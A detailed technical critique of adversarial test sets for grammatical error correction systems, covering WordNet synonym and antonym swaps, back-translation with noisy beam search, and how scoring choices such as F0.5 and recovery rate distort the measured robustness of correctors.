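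Tang and colleagues made their swaps with nlpaug, an open-source Python tool for producing variations of a text. For each word it has to replace, the tool works out the part of speech, collects the synonyms from every matching sense, drops the original word and draws one of the others at random. It uses WordNet unless the user supplies a PPDB file. By default it also chooses which words to change, altering 30% of them, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten. Tang and colleagues based that choice on the corrector's probabilities instead. They name both databases as sources of synonyms without specifying which supplied which, though WordNet alone could account for every synonym they print. (Their bibliography cites the wrong PPDB, a database of pesticide properties at the University of Hertfordshire.)

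Suppose "bicycle" is the vulnerable token in "I likes to drive a bicycle". It is an easy case because, as a noun, it has only one sense in WordNet. It shares that sense with "bike", "cycle" and "wheel", so each has a one-in-three chance of replacing it. "Bike" gives an ordinary sentence with the same two errors, but "I likes to drive a wheel" would baffle most readers because hardly anyone now calls a bicycle a "wheel".

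WordNet stores words in their base form, so replacing a plural noun or past-tense verb adds a grammatical error unless the software restores the ending.

The attack's safeguard for meaning is again edit distance, which barely distinguishes replacing "good" with "fine" from replacing it with "evil".

### Wrong senses and missing antonyms

Most common words have several senses, and nlpaug does not check which one the writer meant. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this with a film review that says "I highly recommend it". In the review, "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only other word WordNet lists for that sense is "commend". But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, and that sense includes "urge" and "advocate". A program that draws synonyms from every sense may well write "I highly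 urge it". To avoid this, it would first have to work out the intended sense from the rest of the sentence, which is called word-sense disambiguation.

Chiang and Lee measured how often synonym replacements have a different sense from the original word. They took 4,140 news texts in which an attack called PWWS had replaced words with WordNet synonyms to fool a topic classifier. They used software to assign a sense to each original word, then checked whether the replacement belonged to the same sense. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% did and 75.4% came from another sense. Most of the rest were different forms of the original word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

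The share of wrong senses in Tang and colleagues' test sets could be lower. PWWS selects replacements that mislead the classifier, and badly fitting words are more likely to do that, whereas nlpaug chooses at random. WordNet also divides senses so finely that a word from a neighbouring sense sometimes fits, and software that assigns senses makes mistakes. Still, a random choice from all the senses of a common word will often be wrong.

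Other sources of synonyms at the time did not solve this problem. Chiang and Lee also examined the top 30 candidates for each word from a set of word vectors and from BERT, a 2018 language model. Word vectors represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. On average, the 30 candidates included about 1.2 WordNet synonyms of any sense with the word vectors, and fewer than one with BERT. This count is strict because even a good substitute counts as a failure if WordNet does not pair it with the original word. Current language models would probably choose better synonyms because they make much better use of the surrounding sentence.

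A different problem with antonyms is that most words have none. WordNet records them between individual words, mainly for standard pairs such as "wet" and "dry", so "soggy" has no antonym of its own even though it is close in meaning to "wet". Nouns and verbs have antonyms less often than adjectives do; "bicycle", for example, has none. TextFlint, another toolkit for robustness tests, allows WordNet antonym swaps only for adjectives.

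If a vulnerable token has no antonym, nlpaug leaves it unchanged. An antonym set should therefore contain fewer changes than a synonym set built from the same vulnerable tokens. Tang and colleagues do not report how many words they changed in either set, so a corrector may score better on the antonym set simply because it faced fewer changes.

### The printed examples

Tang and colleagues give three examples of antonym substitution and three of synonym substitution. Two of the antonym examples show no attack. In one, the source sentence is "For every action there is always pros and cons" and the attacked version is "For every decision, there are always pros and cons", which is identical to the reference. In the other, the attacked version is "They can adopt a daily habit of eating less salt", which differs from its reference only in the initial capital letter. Neither attacked version contains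 an antonym of any word in its source, and an ideal corrector would leave both unchanged.

The other four examples contain real swaps. The table lists the swaps in each sentence and a plausible ideal correction of the altered sentence. These corrections differ from the references that Tang and colleagues print, which are corrections of the unaltered sentences.

| Source sentence | Swaps | Ideal correction | Effect of the swaps |
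|---|---|---|---|
| A good law should be clear and easy to enforce. | "good" to "evil", "clear" to "ill defined", "enforce" to "execute" | An evil law should be ill defined and easy to execute. | Fluent sentence, new meaning |
| To the whole society, it is a duty. | "society" to "guild", "duty" to "obligation" | For the whole guild, it is an obligation. | Fluent sentence, new meaning |
| The law's spirit also include the fairness. | "spirit" to "flavour", "fairness" to "candor" | The spirit of the law also includes candor. | Collocation error |
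| I could understand the feeling of the carrier. | "feeling" to "finger", "carrier" to "carrier wave" | None that makes sense | Nonsense |

The sentence about good laws had no errors before the attack. Afterwards its only grammatical mistake is "A evil", because the new adjective starts with a vowel. An ideal corrector would change only "A" to "An". Changing "evil" back to "good" would reverse the sentence's meaning, so it wouldn't count as a grammar correction. The third swap in this sentence uses a near-synonym rather than an antonym, since executing a law is much the same as enforcing it.

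Of the six synonym swaps, only "obligation" for "duty" clearly keeps the meaning. It also turns "a duty" into "a obligation", a mistake that learners make and that every corrector should be able to fix. "Guild" is a synonym for "society" in a different sense, that of a club or association. But the new sentence is intelligible and still contains the writer's original error, "To" instead of "For", so it would make a good test sentence if the reference were changed to match.

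WordNet lists "flavour" as a synonym of "spirit" in the sense of the general atmosphere of a place. In "the spirit of the law", however, "spirit" refers to intended meaning, a sense it shares with "intent" and "purport". Replacing it with "flavour" therefore creates a collocation error, an unnatural combination of words where English has a customary one. Because "the spirit of the law" is a set phrase, a good editor might well recover "spirit". A more cautious editor would, defensibly, leave "flavour" and correct only the verb and the needless article. No editor could guess that "candor" had replaced "fairness".

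A corrector cannot recover the original wording of the last example. The lookup apparently treated "feeling" as a verb, since "finger" and "feel" can both mean to examine by touch. A "carrier wave" is a radio signal, whereas the essays in CoNLL-2014 that discuss carriers are about genetic testing. The altered sentence is grammatical, so a corrector might reasonably leave it unchanged. The attack also removed one of the writer's own errors, "feeling", which the reference corrects to "feelings".

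Tang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how common each outcome is in the full test sets. But they show that a single method produces sentences that call for different responses. A corrector should keep the new word in a fluent sentence and may replace it in a collocation error. Nonsense sentences have no right answer and should not be in the test. Scoring against the old references misses these differences because those references always contain the original word.

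### The case against dictionary swaps

Wang and Zheng had ruled out synonym replacement for this task three years earlier. They observed that it came from tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, where the attacker wants to change the model's answer without changing the meaning of the text. They did not explain why it fails for grammar correction, but testing against an unchanged reference is unfair whether or not the synonym fits. A synonym that fits, like "bike" for "bicycle", adds no error and only changes the right answer. One that doesn't fit may add an error, but often nobody could work out the original word from it.

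Wang and Zheng were not entirely consistent, since their own fallback rules allow synonyms for adjectives and adverbs.

Antonyms fit the task even less well, going by Tang and colleagues' own account of what correctors are for. They sort errors into five levels (lexical, syntactic, semantic, discourse and pragmatic) and explain that correctors mainly deal with the first three. Their example of a pragmatic error is "I need sunscreen because it rains so hard", where a reader needs common sense, not grammar, to see that the writer meant an umbrella. An antonym swap that makes a sentence implausible will usually produce a pragmatic error, while one that leaves the sentence plausible, such as the swap of "good" for "evil", produces no error.

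Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) had a related reason to distrust automatic changes in *RobustGEC*. They wanted to alter the words around an error without affecting the error itself. Automatic synonym substitution turned "I have a lot of friend" into "I have a lots of friend", adding a second error, because "lot" and "lots" count as synonyms but "a lots of" is ungrammatical. In their other example, deleting "yesterday" from "He will give a talk yesterday" removes the only error. Replacing "yesterday" with an antonym could also remove it, since "He will give a talk tomorrow" is correct.

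Because of these cases, Zhang and colleagues had people make the changes for their benchmark. A change could not add an error or alter an existing one. The examples from Tang and colleagues break both rules. "A evil" and "a obligation" are new errors, and swapping "feeling" for "finger" removes an existing one.

Automatically swapping words can introduce an error like "a lots of", which would be good to plant on purpose because learners write it and any competent editor can repair it. But the swaps add such errors to some sentences and not others, and the tester has no record of which. A low score could therefore mean that the corrector missed real errors, or that it correctly kept harmless new words.

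The most detailed evidence on the quality of synonym attacks comes from text classification. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on classifiers that judged whether film or business reviews were positive or negative. Both attacks swap words for supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. They take these synonyms from word vectors that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Morris and colleagues checked whether the altered text kept its meaning, whether it stayed grammatical, and whether people could tell it had been altered.

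To test whether meaning was preserved, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack method and data set, and had ten paid online judges compare each altered text with its original. The judges rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues avoided that question because people tend to call two texts similar when most of the words match, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. They required an average of at least 4 ("agree") for an attack to be valid. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

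They checked the texts' grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source tool. It found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "they does" and "can't compares". The wrong-sense problem occurred here too, as when TextFooler replaced a "surprisingly romantic ride" with a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" in one review.

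To test whether the changes were noticeable, Morris and colleagues mixed altered film-review sentences with unaltered ones and asked judges to tell them apart. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 57% of the altered sentences and mistook the other 43% for unaltered ones.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits. They required a much closer match between the swapped words and between the whole sentences, and rejected any swap that LanguageTool flagged as an error. The ratings for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack now rarely worked:

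| Data set | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that really preserve meaning and grammar. That is probably right, but the fall in the attack's success rate overstates this robustness. Strict limits also leave the attack far fewer words to try in each sentence, so it would succeed less often even if each remaining swap were as harmful as those allowed before.

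These results do not transfer directly to Tang and colleagues' test sets. The attacks drew their synonyms from a different source and kept swapping words until the classifier failed, while nlpaug makes its substitutions once, without using the corrector's output. However, Tang and colleagues describe no human ratings or grammar filter, and their antonym set is not meant to preserve meaning. They still need to show that their sentences are usable, and the printed examples do not support this.

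A grammar filter would be hard to apply here anyway. A grammar checker can throw out bad swaps in tests of a sentiment classifier, but in tests of a grammar corrector, the filter has to be better at finding errors than the corrector is, or it will let through the cases that matter. LanguageTool is not good enough for this. Chiang and Lee found that it missed most wrong verb forms, so the strict version of TextFooler probably let some grammatical errors through too.

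### What a word swap can still test

When learners choose the wrong word, it is often close in meaning to the right one. Tang and colleagues give the example "I had a big conversation yesterday", where the writer needed "long". "Drive a bicycle" is the same sort of mistake. A learner who looked up "spirit" in a thesaurus could write "the flavour of the law". Even recent correctors such as the fine-tuned GPT-4o often miss these errors, so a test focused on word choice would be useful.

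WordNet is a poor source for such a test, though. A learner might confuse "big" with "long" in front of "conversation", but is unlikely to write "finger" for "feeling". The table of learner errors that Mapping & Rules uses contains wrong words that people have written, and a tester could select the near-synonyms from it. WordNet's advantage is that it has synonyms for many words that never appear as corrections in the learner data.

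A swap can also be useful when it adds no error, as with "tricycle" for "bicycle". A corrector should repair "To the whole guild" just as it repairs "To the whole society". The new word doesn't have to be a synonym, as long as the sentence still makes sense and the original error needs the same repair. So "guild" is a good replacement for "society", even though it comes from the wrong sense of the word.

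Antonym swaps could also test for over-correction, since they are an easy way to produce unusual statements that a corrector should not normalize. A sequence-to-sequence corrector outputs the words to which it assigns the highest probability, and "a good law should be clear" is a much more likely sentence than one saying that an evil law should be ill defined. The score would have to reward the corrector for leaving "evil" in place, because scoring against the original reference would reward changing it to "good".

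## Generating errors by back-translation

Tang and colleagues generated their fourth kind of attack set by back-translation. They passed each test sentence through a second sequence-to-sequence model, trained to turn correct English into faulty English, and used the output as the new source sentence. Back-translation can change any part of a sentence and needs no list of substitute words. Researchers developed it to produce training data, and most of its problems as a test come from that.

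### From machine translation to grammar correction

A system that translates English into German learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Such pairs are scarce, but German text on its own is plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) created more pairs by automatically translating German text into English. The machine-translated English served as the input and the original German as the output. Clumsy English did little harm, because the system only had to learn to write German. The extra pairs raised scores for translation between English and German by 2.8 to 3.7 points of BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

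Grammar correction has the same shortage of training pairs, and back-translation can be applied to it by treating faulty English as one language and correct English as the other. Researchers train a reverse model on swapped pairs, with the correction as input and the learner's sentence as output. The model can then add errors to newspaper articles or Wikipedia, and the original text serves as the correction. Bryant and colleagues date the first use of back-translation for error detection to 2017. A year later, Xie, Genthial and colleagues applied it to correction in *Noising and Denoising Natural Language*.

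### Why ordinary beam search produces too few errors

Xie and colleagues found that a reverse model with ordinary beam search makes far fewer errors than learners do. They call this the one-to-many problem. A correct sentence has many possible faulty versions, each consisting mostly of correct phrases.

Suppose that learners get each word of a ten-word sentence right 90% of the time, and that the most common mistake for each word accounts for half of the remaining 10%. They then get the whole sentence right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so about two thirds of their versions contain an error. But those errors are spread over many different versions, and even the most likely of these has a probability of only about 2%, which makes the error-free version 18 times as probable. Beam search looks for the most probable output, so it will nearly always return the sentence without errors, even if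 the model's probabilities match learners' behaviour perfectly.

Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction*, found that a corrector trained on text from such a reverse model scored lower than one trained only on real learner data. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the extra text raised the corrector's F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 from 44.5 to 46.8 but lowered it on JFLEG from 62.0 to 61.3.

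One remedy is to draw each word at random according to its probability. In the example above, this would put errors in about two thirds of the sentences, the same share as in learners' writing. Xie and colleagues instead kept the beam search and added noise to its scores.

### Adding noise to the search

Each time beam search is about to drop its lowest-scoring unfinished sentences, Xie and colleagues first subtract a random penalty from every score:

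s′(h) = s(h) − r × β

Here h is an unfinished sentence, s(h) is its score (the log-probability of the words so far), r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each h, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the noise. With β at 0, this is ordinary beam search. (Xie and colleagues write the penalty as an addition, but the sign makes no difference to the ranking, because 1 − r is as random as r.)

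Tang and colleagues set β to 6. Scores are logarithms, so the largest possible penalty divides a sentence's probability by e⁶, or about 400. Suppose a reverse model receives "I like to ride a bicycle", has written "I like to", and gives "ride" a probability of 0.9 and "drive" 0.05. Their scores differ by 2.9. If the decoder keeps only one unfinished sentence, it chooses "drive" whenever the penalty on "ride" exceeds the penalty on "drive" by more than 2.9, which happens about 13% of the time. With β at 1, the penalties could never differ by that much, so the decoder would never choose "drive". With β at 6, if every word in a ten-word sentence had one such alternative, about three quarters of the sentences would contain an error.

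The penalty favours unlikely words, which are not always errors. In an illustration by Xie and colleagues, ordinary decoding gives "How are you", while decoding with noise and a beam of two gives "How is you" and "How is he". A learner might write "How is you" by mistake, but "How is he" is correct English with a different meaning. This can happen because the decoder can follow an unexpected "is" with a word that fits.

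Random penalties raised F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 to 49.0 when Xie and colleagues trained their corrector on 1.3 million real pairs and a million generated ones. A corrector trained on 3.3 million real pairs scored only slightly higher, at 49.4. Penalising only the top-ranked sentence, or penalising each sentence according to its rank, did no better than ordinary beam search. When the researchers compared generated sentences with learners' own, they could hardly tell which were which.

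The value of 6 comes from Kiyono and colleagues, who tried several strengths and kept the one that produced the best corrector. They also tested drawing words at random, which gave almost the same F0.5 (39.6 against 39.7), and preferred the noisy search partly because it was 1.2 times as fast. Tang and colleagues used the same value with a different reverse model and do not report trying others. Nobody chose this value for testing. If a few sentences in a large training set are damaged beyond repair, a corrector can still learn from the others, but in a test each damaged sentence counts as a failure.

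### The reverse model and the errors it writes

Tang and colleagues' reverse model is a large Transformer, the same architecture as Wang and Zheng's plain corrector. According to their table of settings, they trained it first on nine million pairs with artificial errors (PIE-synthetic) and then on Lang-8, about 1.1 million sentences from a forum for language learners. Their main text mentions only the artificial pairs. If the main text is right, the model never saw a learner's mistake.

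Only 51% of the Lang-8 sentences contain errors, and Tang and colleagues do not mention removing the rest. If they kept them, nearly half of the Lang-8 examples trained the reverse model to copy its input unchanged, which would be a second reason for it to make too few errors.

Wang and Zheng, who used the same noise strength of 6, observed that back-translation mostly replaces prepositions and adds or drops articles. In their example, "give you an idea" becomes "give you the idea". In an example from Kiyono and colleagues, the reverse model adds a preposition and drops an article, turning "He died there, but the death date is not clear" into "He died at there, but death date is not clear".

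Wang and Zheng think this happens because these mistakes are the most common in the training data. The small number of articles probably matters too, because each wrong article is likely enough that a small effect from the penalty can make the model choose it, while the probability of a wrong noun is spread over dozens of words. But Wang and Zheng give no counts, and they were arguing for a rival method. Xie and colleagues describe the errors from their own reverse model as rich and diverse.

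For a similar reason, the method rarely produces a kind of error that is missing from its training pairs. The reverse model learns which mistakes are plausible only from those pairs. If no learner wrote "steer a bicycle" or anything similar, the model might give "steer" a probability of 0.0001 and "ride" 0.9. "Ride" is then 9,000 times as probable, so a penalty worth a factor of 400 cannot reverse their order in a single comparison. The reverse model can still apply a familiar mistake to new words, such as dropping the article before a noun it has never seen with an error. But a test built this way provides little evidence about mistakes that are rare in the learner data, such as those by writers whose first language is poorly represented there.

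### Why Tang and colleagues call the attack continuous

Tang and colleagues describe their word-replacement attacks as discrete and back-translation as continuous, because they wanted to disturb the input "in the representation space". That phrase normally refers to the vectors of numbers, called embeddings, into which a model converts its input tokens. An attacker can shift these vectors slightly in whichever direction raises the model's error most:

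E′ = E + τ × g / ‖g‖

E is the embeddings, g is the gradient of the model's training loss with respect to them (the direction in which the loss grows fastest), and τ is the size of the shift. The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to real words, so nobody could type the altered input. This is also a white-box attack. Tang and colleagues use it elsewhere in the same paper as a training method to compare with their own.

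Back-translation produces ordinary text. It adds random noise when ranking unfinished sentences and leaves the embeddings unchanged. The most charitable reading of "continuous" is that the reverse model rewrites the whole sentence through its internal vectors, so the tester doesn't pick the words to change. Tang and colleagues therefore have to align the old and new sentences afterwards to find the changes.

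The method doesn't use the corrector under test either. The other three attacks target words with low probabilities, whereas the reverse model works the same way for every corrector. This makes back-translation a weaker attack but a fairer comparison, since every corrector can be tested on the same sentences and none of them was used to choose the targets.

### When the reverse model repairs the sentence

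A reverse model is trained with correct English as its input. Tang and colleagues instead gave theirs the source sentences of the standard test sets, most of which already contain errors. When the input contains an error, the model may copy it, replace it with another or write the correct word. The last outcome is quite likely, because even learners' sentences consist mostly of correct phrases, so the decoder has learned to assign those phrases a high probability.

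Tang and colleagues print three examples:

| Source sentence | Changes by the reverse model | Changes in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| For example, within a family, | "within" to "under" | "a" to "the" |
| Genetic risk refers more to your chance of… | "refers" to "means" | deletes "more" |
| Genetic risk does carry its consequences. | "risk" to "risks", "does" to "do"; deletes "its" | deletes "risk" and "its" |

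The first example is what a tester would want. "Under a family" is a mistake a learner could plausibly make, and most editors would change "under" to "within" or "in". The writer's original error, "a" instead of "the", is still there.

In the second example, the reverse model keeps the needless "more" and changes the verb. An editor could restore "refers to", but could also delete "more to" and write "Genetic risk means your chance of inheriting a disorder or disease". This smaller change reads well enough but would lose points because the reference has "refers to".

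The third altered sentence, "Genetic risks do carry consequences", has no errors at all. The reverse model dropped "its", which is exactly what the reference does, and changed "risk" to "risks". A tool that swaps single words would have produced "Genetic risks does", a good test of subject-verb agreement. The reverse model, which takes its own earlier words into account, went on to write "do". A corrector should leave this sentence alone. To match the reference, it would have to delete "risks" and change "do" back to "does", which would make the sentence ungrammatical. (The reference has lost the word "risk", through a mistake either by the annotator or in printing.)

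The two supposed antonym swaps that contain no antonym are more likely to come from a copying mistake than from a reverse model. They also read like a reverse model's repairs, but a model that saw only the source sentence would be unlikely to guess that the annotator had replaced "action" with "decision".

One of the three examples is a clear repair, but Tang and colleagues don't report how many repairs the full attack sets contain. They also don't mention a filter, although one already existed. Bryant and colleagues describe a 2019 method that uses a language model to check that each generated sentence is less probable than its original, and so presumably less grammatical. This check might well have caught the third example.

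A tester could also avoid the problem by giving the reverse model the reference instead of the source sentence. The input would then be correct English, as in training, and the reference would remain a valid answer. But the test would no longer include the writer's own errors, so it couldn't show whether new errors make the old ones harder to correct.

### Overlap with the correctors' training data

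By 2023, many correctors had been trained on back-translated errors. Tang and colleagues tested seven correctors, and the one they call Transformer is the system of Kiyono and colleagues. Its pre-training data consisted of 70 million newspaper sentences to which a reverse model had added errors, using the same noisy beam search with β at 6. The sentences produced by the attack therefore closely resemble those in this corrector's pre-training data. Another of the seven, LM-Critic, was trained on back-translation output that had been automatically checked for quality.

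The overlap extends to the reverse model's training data. Tang and colleagues list PIE-synthetic and Lang-8 among the data for training correctors. A corrector trained on these pairs has learned to correct the same mistakes that the reverse model learned to produce.

The correctors had not necessarily seen the test sentences. Tang's reverse model also differs from that of Kiyono and colleagues, and student essays differ from newspaper articles. But familiarity with the type of error can help, which may be why Wang and Zheng's back-translation model repaired more planted errors than their noise-trained one. All seven correctors had higher recall on the back-translated version of CoNLL-2014 than on the original, which could reflect familiar errors, repairs by the reverse model, or both.

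Tang and colleagues chose back-translation partly because it was a standard source of training data before large pre-trained language models arrived. They wanted to know whether correctors built on such models could withstand "such simple adversarial noise". To find out, they would need to compare correctors built with and without pre-trained models that have had the same exposure to back-translated errors. Their seven correctors differ in both respects, so a good score on this attack set may show only that a corrector was trained on similar errors.

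## Scoring a corrector on altered sentences

Tang and colleagues' reverse model turned "Genetic risk does carry its consequences" into a correct sentence, which a corrector would have to damage to match the printed reference. How much a corrector's score drops on such a sentence depends on the scoring measure. Researchers have used three measures on attack sets, and they can rank the same correctors differently.

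### The three measures

The simplest measure is the drop in the corrector's F0.5 from the clean test set to the attack set. Wang and Zheng rely on it, as do Tang and colleagues, and *CoCoGEC* still reports its main results as F0.5 on perturbed test sets. F0.5 covers the whole sentence, so it reflects the writer's own errors, the planted ones and any needless edits. Because it combines them in one number, a drop could come from any of the three.

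The correction rate covers only the planted errors, so a corrector that repaired all of them but stopped repairing the writer's own errors would have a perfect rate. Wang and Zheng also do not say what counts as a repair, so it is unclear whether a corrector gets credit for an acceptable word other than the original.

Tang and colleagues based their recovery rate on the correction rate and wrote out the procedure. It needs the altered source sentence, a list of the attacked positions, the reference and the corrector's output:

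1. Align the altered source sentence with the reference, using ERRANT, and find the reference word that corresponds to each attacked position.
2. Align the reference with the output, and find the output word that corresponds to each of those reference words.
3. Compare the two words. If they are identical, the corrector has recovered that position.
4. Count the sentence as recovered only if every attacked position in it is recovered.

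The token-level rate (TR) is the share of attacked words recovered, and the sentence-level rate (SR) is the share of sentences recovered. With one attacked word per sentence, the two are equal.

In the altered sentence "However within some seldom diseases," the attack changed the second and fourth words. The reference is "However, for some rare diseases," and its extra comma moves the corresponding words, "for" and "rare", to the third and fifth positions. If the corrector returns "However, in some rare diseases," the fifth position matches but the third does not. The corrector has then recovered one word out of two, and the sentence counts as a failure even though "in some rare diseases" is good English.

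Scoring by recovery rate is therefore stricter than a teacher's marking would be. The procedure also uses one reference per sentence, although CoNLL-2014 has two official ones, and it has no rule for an attacked word that the reference deletes. In that case, the calculation as described would score the corrector on a neighbouring, unattacked word.

### Why the token-level rate falls

Tang and colleagues report that both rates fall sharply as the number of attacked words rises. For the corrector they call Transformer, TR falls from 32.6% with one attacked word to 23.5% with two and 16.1% with three, while SR falls from 32.6% to 13.3% and 4.1%. SR has to fall, because a corrector that repairs each word a third of the time will repair all three only about 4% of the time. The fall in TR is more surprising and suggests that errors make each other harder to repair, whereas Wang and Zheng found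 almost the same correction rate with one planted error as with three.

The likely explanation is a counting error. The printed procedure, which is for SR, stops checking a sentence at the first word that fails to match. This doesn't affect SR, because one failure already decides the result. But if the program for TR also stopped there, it would miss any words recovered later in the list, while still dividing by the total number of attacked words.

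The published figures allow a check. When two words are attacked and the program stops early, the average number of recovered words it counts per sentence equals the share of sentences where the first word is recovered plus the share where both are. The first share is therefore 2 × TR − SR, and it should be close to the recovery rate with one attacked word if the program checks the weakest word first. The table gives the result for all seven correctors. The first four are sequence-to-sequence correctors, and the others are versions of GECToR built on three different pre-trained models.

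| Corrector | One attacked word: TR | Two attacked words: TR | Two attacked words: SR | 2 × TR − SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 32.6% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 33.7% |
| BERT-fuse | 33.6% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| BART | 38.2% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 37.8% |
| LM-Critic | 34.5% | 23.5% | 12.9% | 34.1% |
| GECToR (RoBERTa) | 36.9% | 26.5% | 16.1% | 36.9% |
| GECToR (BERT) | 33.4% | 23.2% | 13.4% | 33.0% |
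| GECToR (XLNet) | 35.5% | 25.8% | 15.4% | 36.2% |

The first and last columns never differ by more than 1.4 points. If the program had counted every word, 2 × TR − SR would be the share of sentences in which the corrector recovered at least one of the two words. That share should rise when the corrector has a second word to recover, and there is no obvious reason for it to stay the same in all seven cases.

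The figures for three attacked words also fit. An early stop would produce the Transformer's figures if the corrector recovered the first word in about 33% of sentences, the first two in 11% and all three in 4%, which means recovering each successive word about a third of the time. This is an inference from the published numbers. If it is right, the two studies agree, and neither shows that correctors do worse on each error when a sentence has more errors.

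### When the measures disagree

In Wang and Zheng's test with one planted error, the model trained on back-translated text repaired slightly more of the planted errors than the plain Transformer (19.7% against 18.9%) and had a slightly higher F0.5 after the attack. Its F0.5 fell by 16.4 points, against 12.8 for the Transformer, which makes it less robust by that measure. But it lost more only because it started from a higher clean score.

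The size of a drop also depends on the starting point. Suppose an attack adds the same number of wrong edits to the output of two correctors. Precision will fall a long way for a corrector that makes few edits and gets most of them right, but will barely change for one that already makes many needless edits. The second corrector then looks more robust, although the attack had the same effect on both outputs.

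The measures also disagree about Wang and Zheng's own adversarially trained models. They pre-trained a corrector on adversarial examples, then trained it further on fresh ones:

| Further adversarial training | Clean F0.5 | F0.5, one error added | Drop | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 26.5% |
| One epoch | 54.0 | 40.2 | 13.8 | 36.0% |
| Three epochs | 52.0 | 39.9 | 12.1 | 39.5% |

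The model's F0.5 on the attacked sentences gets worse, even though its correction rate rises and the drop from clean to attacked F0.5 shrinks. The drop shrinks only because the clean score falls even more. The model learns to repair more of the planted errors, but it must be missing more errors or making more needless edits elsewhere in the sentences.

Two of Tang and colleagues' correctors also switch rank depending on the measure. On the Mapping & Rules version of CoNLL-2014, the XLNet version of GECToR scores 42.7 and BART scores 36.8. But when each sentence has one attacked word, BART has the higher recovery rate, at 38.2% compared with 35.5% for the XLNet version.

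A drop in F0.5 is hard to interpret without the clean score, the attacked score and the correction rate. Readers also need to know what the scorer compares the output with, because the attacked score depends on it.

### Scoring against an unchanged reference

Consider this sentence, with three errors:

"The boy next door like to drive his bicycle to the shop because it relax him."

The reference changes "like" to "likes", "drive" to "ride" and "relax" to "relaxes". Suppose a corrector repairs "like" and "relax", misses "drive", and needlessly changes "the shop" to "a shop". Two of its three edits are right, and the reference has three edits, so precision, recall and F0.5 are all 0.67.

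Now a tester swaps three other words for acceptable synonyms: "boy" becomes "lad", "bicycle" becomes "bike" and "because" becomes "since". The corrector makes the same three edits as before and correctly leaves the synonyms alone, but its score can still come out in three different ways.

| How the tester scores the output | Edits proposed | Edits in the reference | Right | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
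|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swaps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Original source, original reference | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Altered source, original reference | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Altered source, reference with the synonyms | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the scorer compares the output with the original source sentence. It finds "lad" where the source has "boy" and attributes the change to the corrector. The three synonyms count as three false edits, which halves precision. In the third row, the scorer compares the output with the sentence the corrector actually received, but the reference still has "boy", "bicycle" and "because". The synonyms now count as three errors that the corrector missed, which halves recall. F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall, so the second method lowers the score almost three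 times as much as the third.

The M2 scorer, which Dahlmeier and Ng (2012) introduced in *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, cannot avoid this. It can group the differences between source and output in whichever way helps the corrector, but it cannot leave a difference out. Extra references don't help either if annotators wrote them all for the original sentence, because none of them will contain "lad".

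The scorer's reference file is easy to update when a swap replaces one word with another and touches none of the edits. The tester can make the same change to the source sentence in the file and keep the edits as they are. Someone still has to check that each swap neither adds nor removes an error. Zhang and colleagues, who had people make the swaps, also scored whether a corrector treats different versions of a sentence consistently.

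Planted errors cause a different distortion. Suppose the tester plants three errors in the same sentence instead of three synonyms, and the corrector repairs one of them. If the scorer uses the original source, the two remaining errors count as false edits, and the corrector gets no credit for the repair because the output there matches the original. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/3 and F0.5 falls to 0.43.

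If the scorer uses the altered source and the reference includes the three new repairs, three of the corrector's four edits are right, and the reference contains six. Precision rises to 0.75, recall falls to 0.5 and F0.5 is 0.68, slightly higher than before the attack, although the corrector missed two of the three planted errors. The same output therefore shows a serious loss or a small gain depending on how it is scored, while the correction rate is 33% in both cases.

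### Which source sentence did the published scores use?

Tang and colleagues say only that they scored the attack sets with the same tools as the clean ones. They don't say which source sentence the scorer compared the output with, or whether they altered the references. Their scores, however, look much more like the second row of the table than the third. These are the Transformer's results on CoNLL-2014:

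| Version of CoNLL-2014 | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.9 | 43.9 | 61.8 |
| Synonyms | 24.1 | 33.1 | 25.5 |
| Back-translation | 33.0 | 48.9 | 35.3 |

On the synonym set, the Transformer lost almost two thirds of its precision but only a quarter of its recall. Scoring against the altered source and the old reference should reduce recall more than precision, because every synonym left in place would lower only recall.

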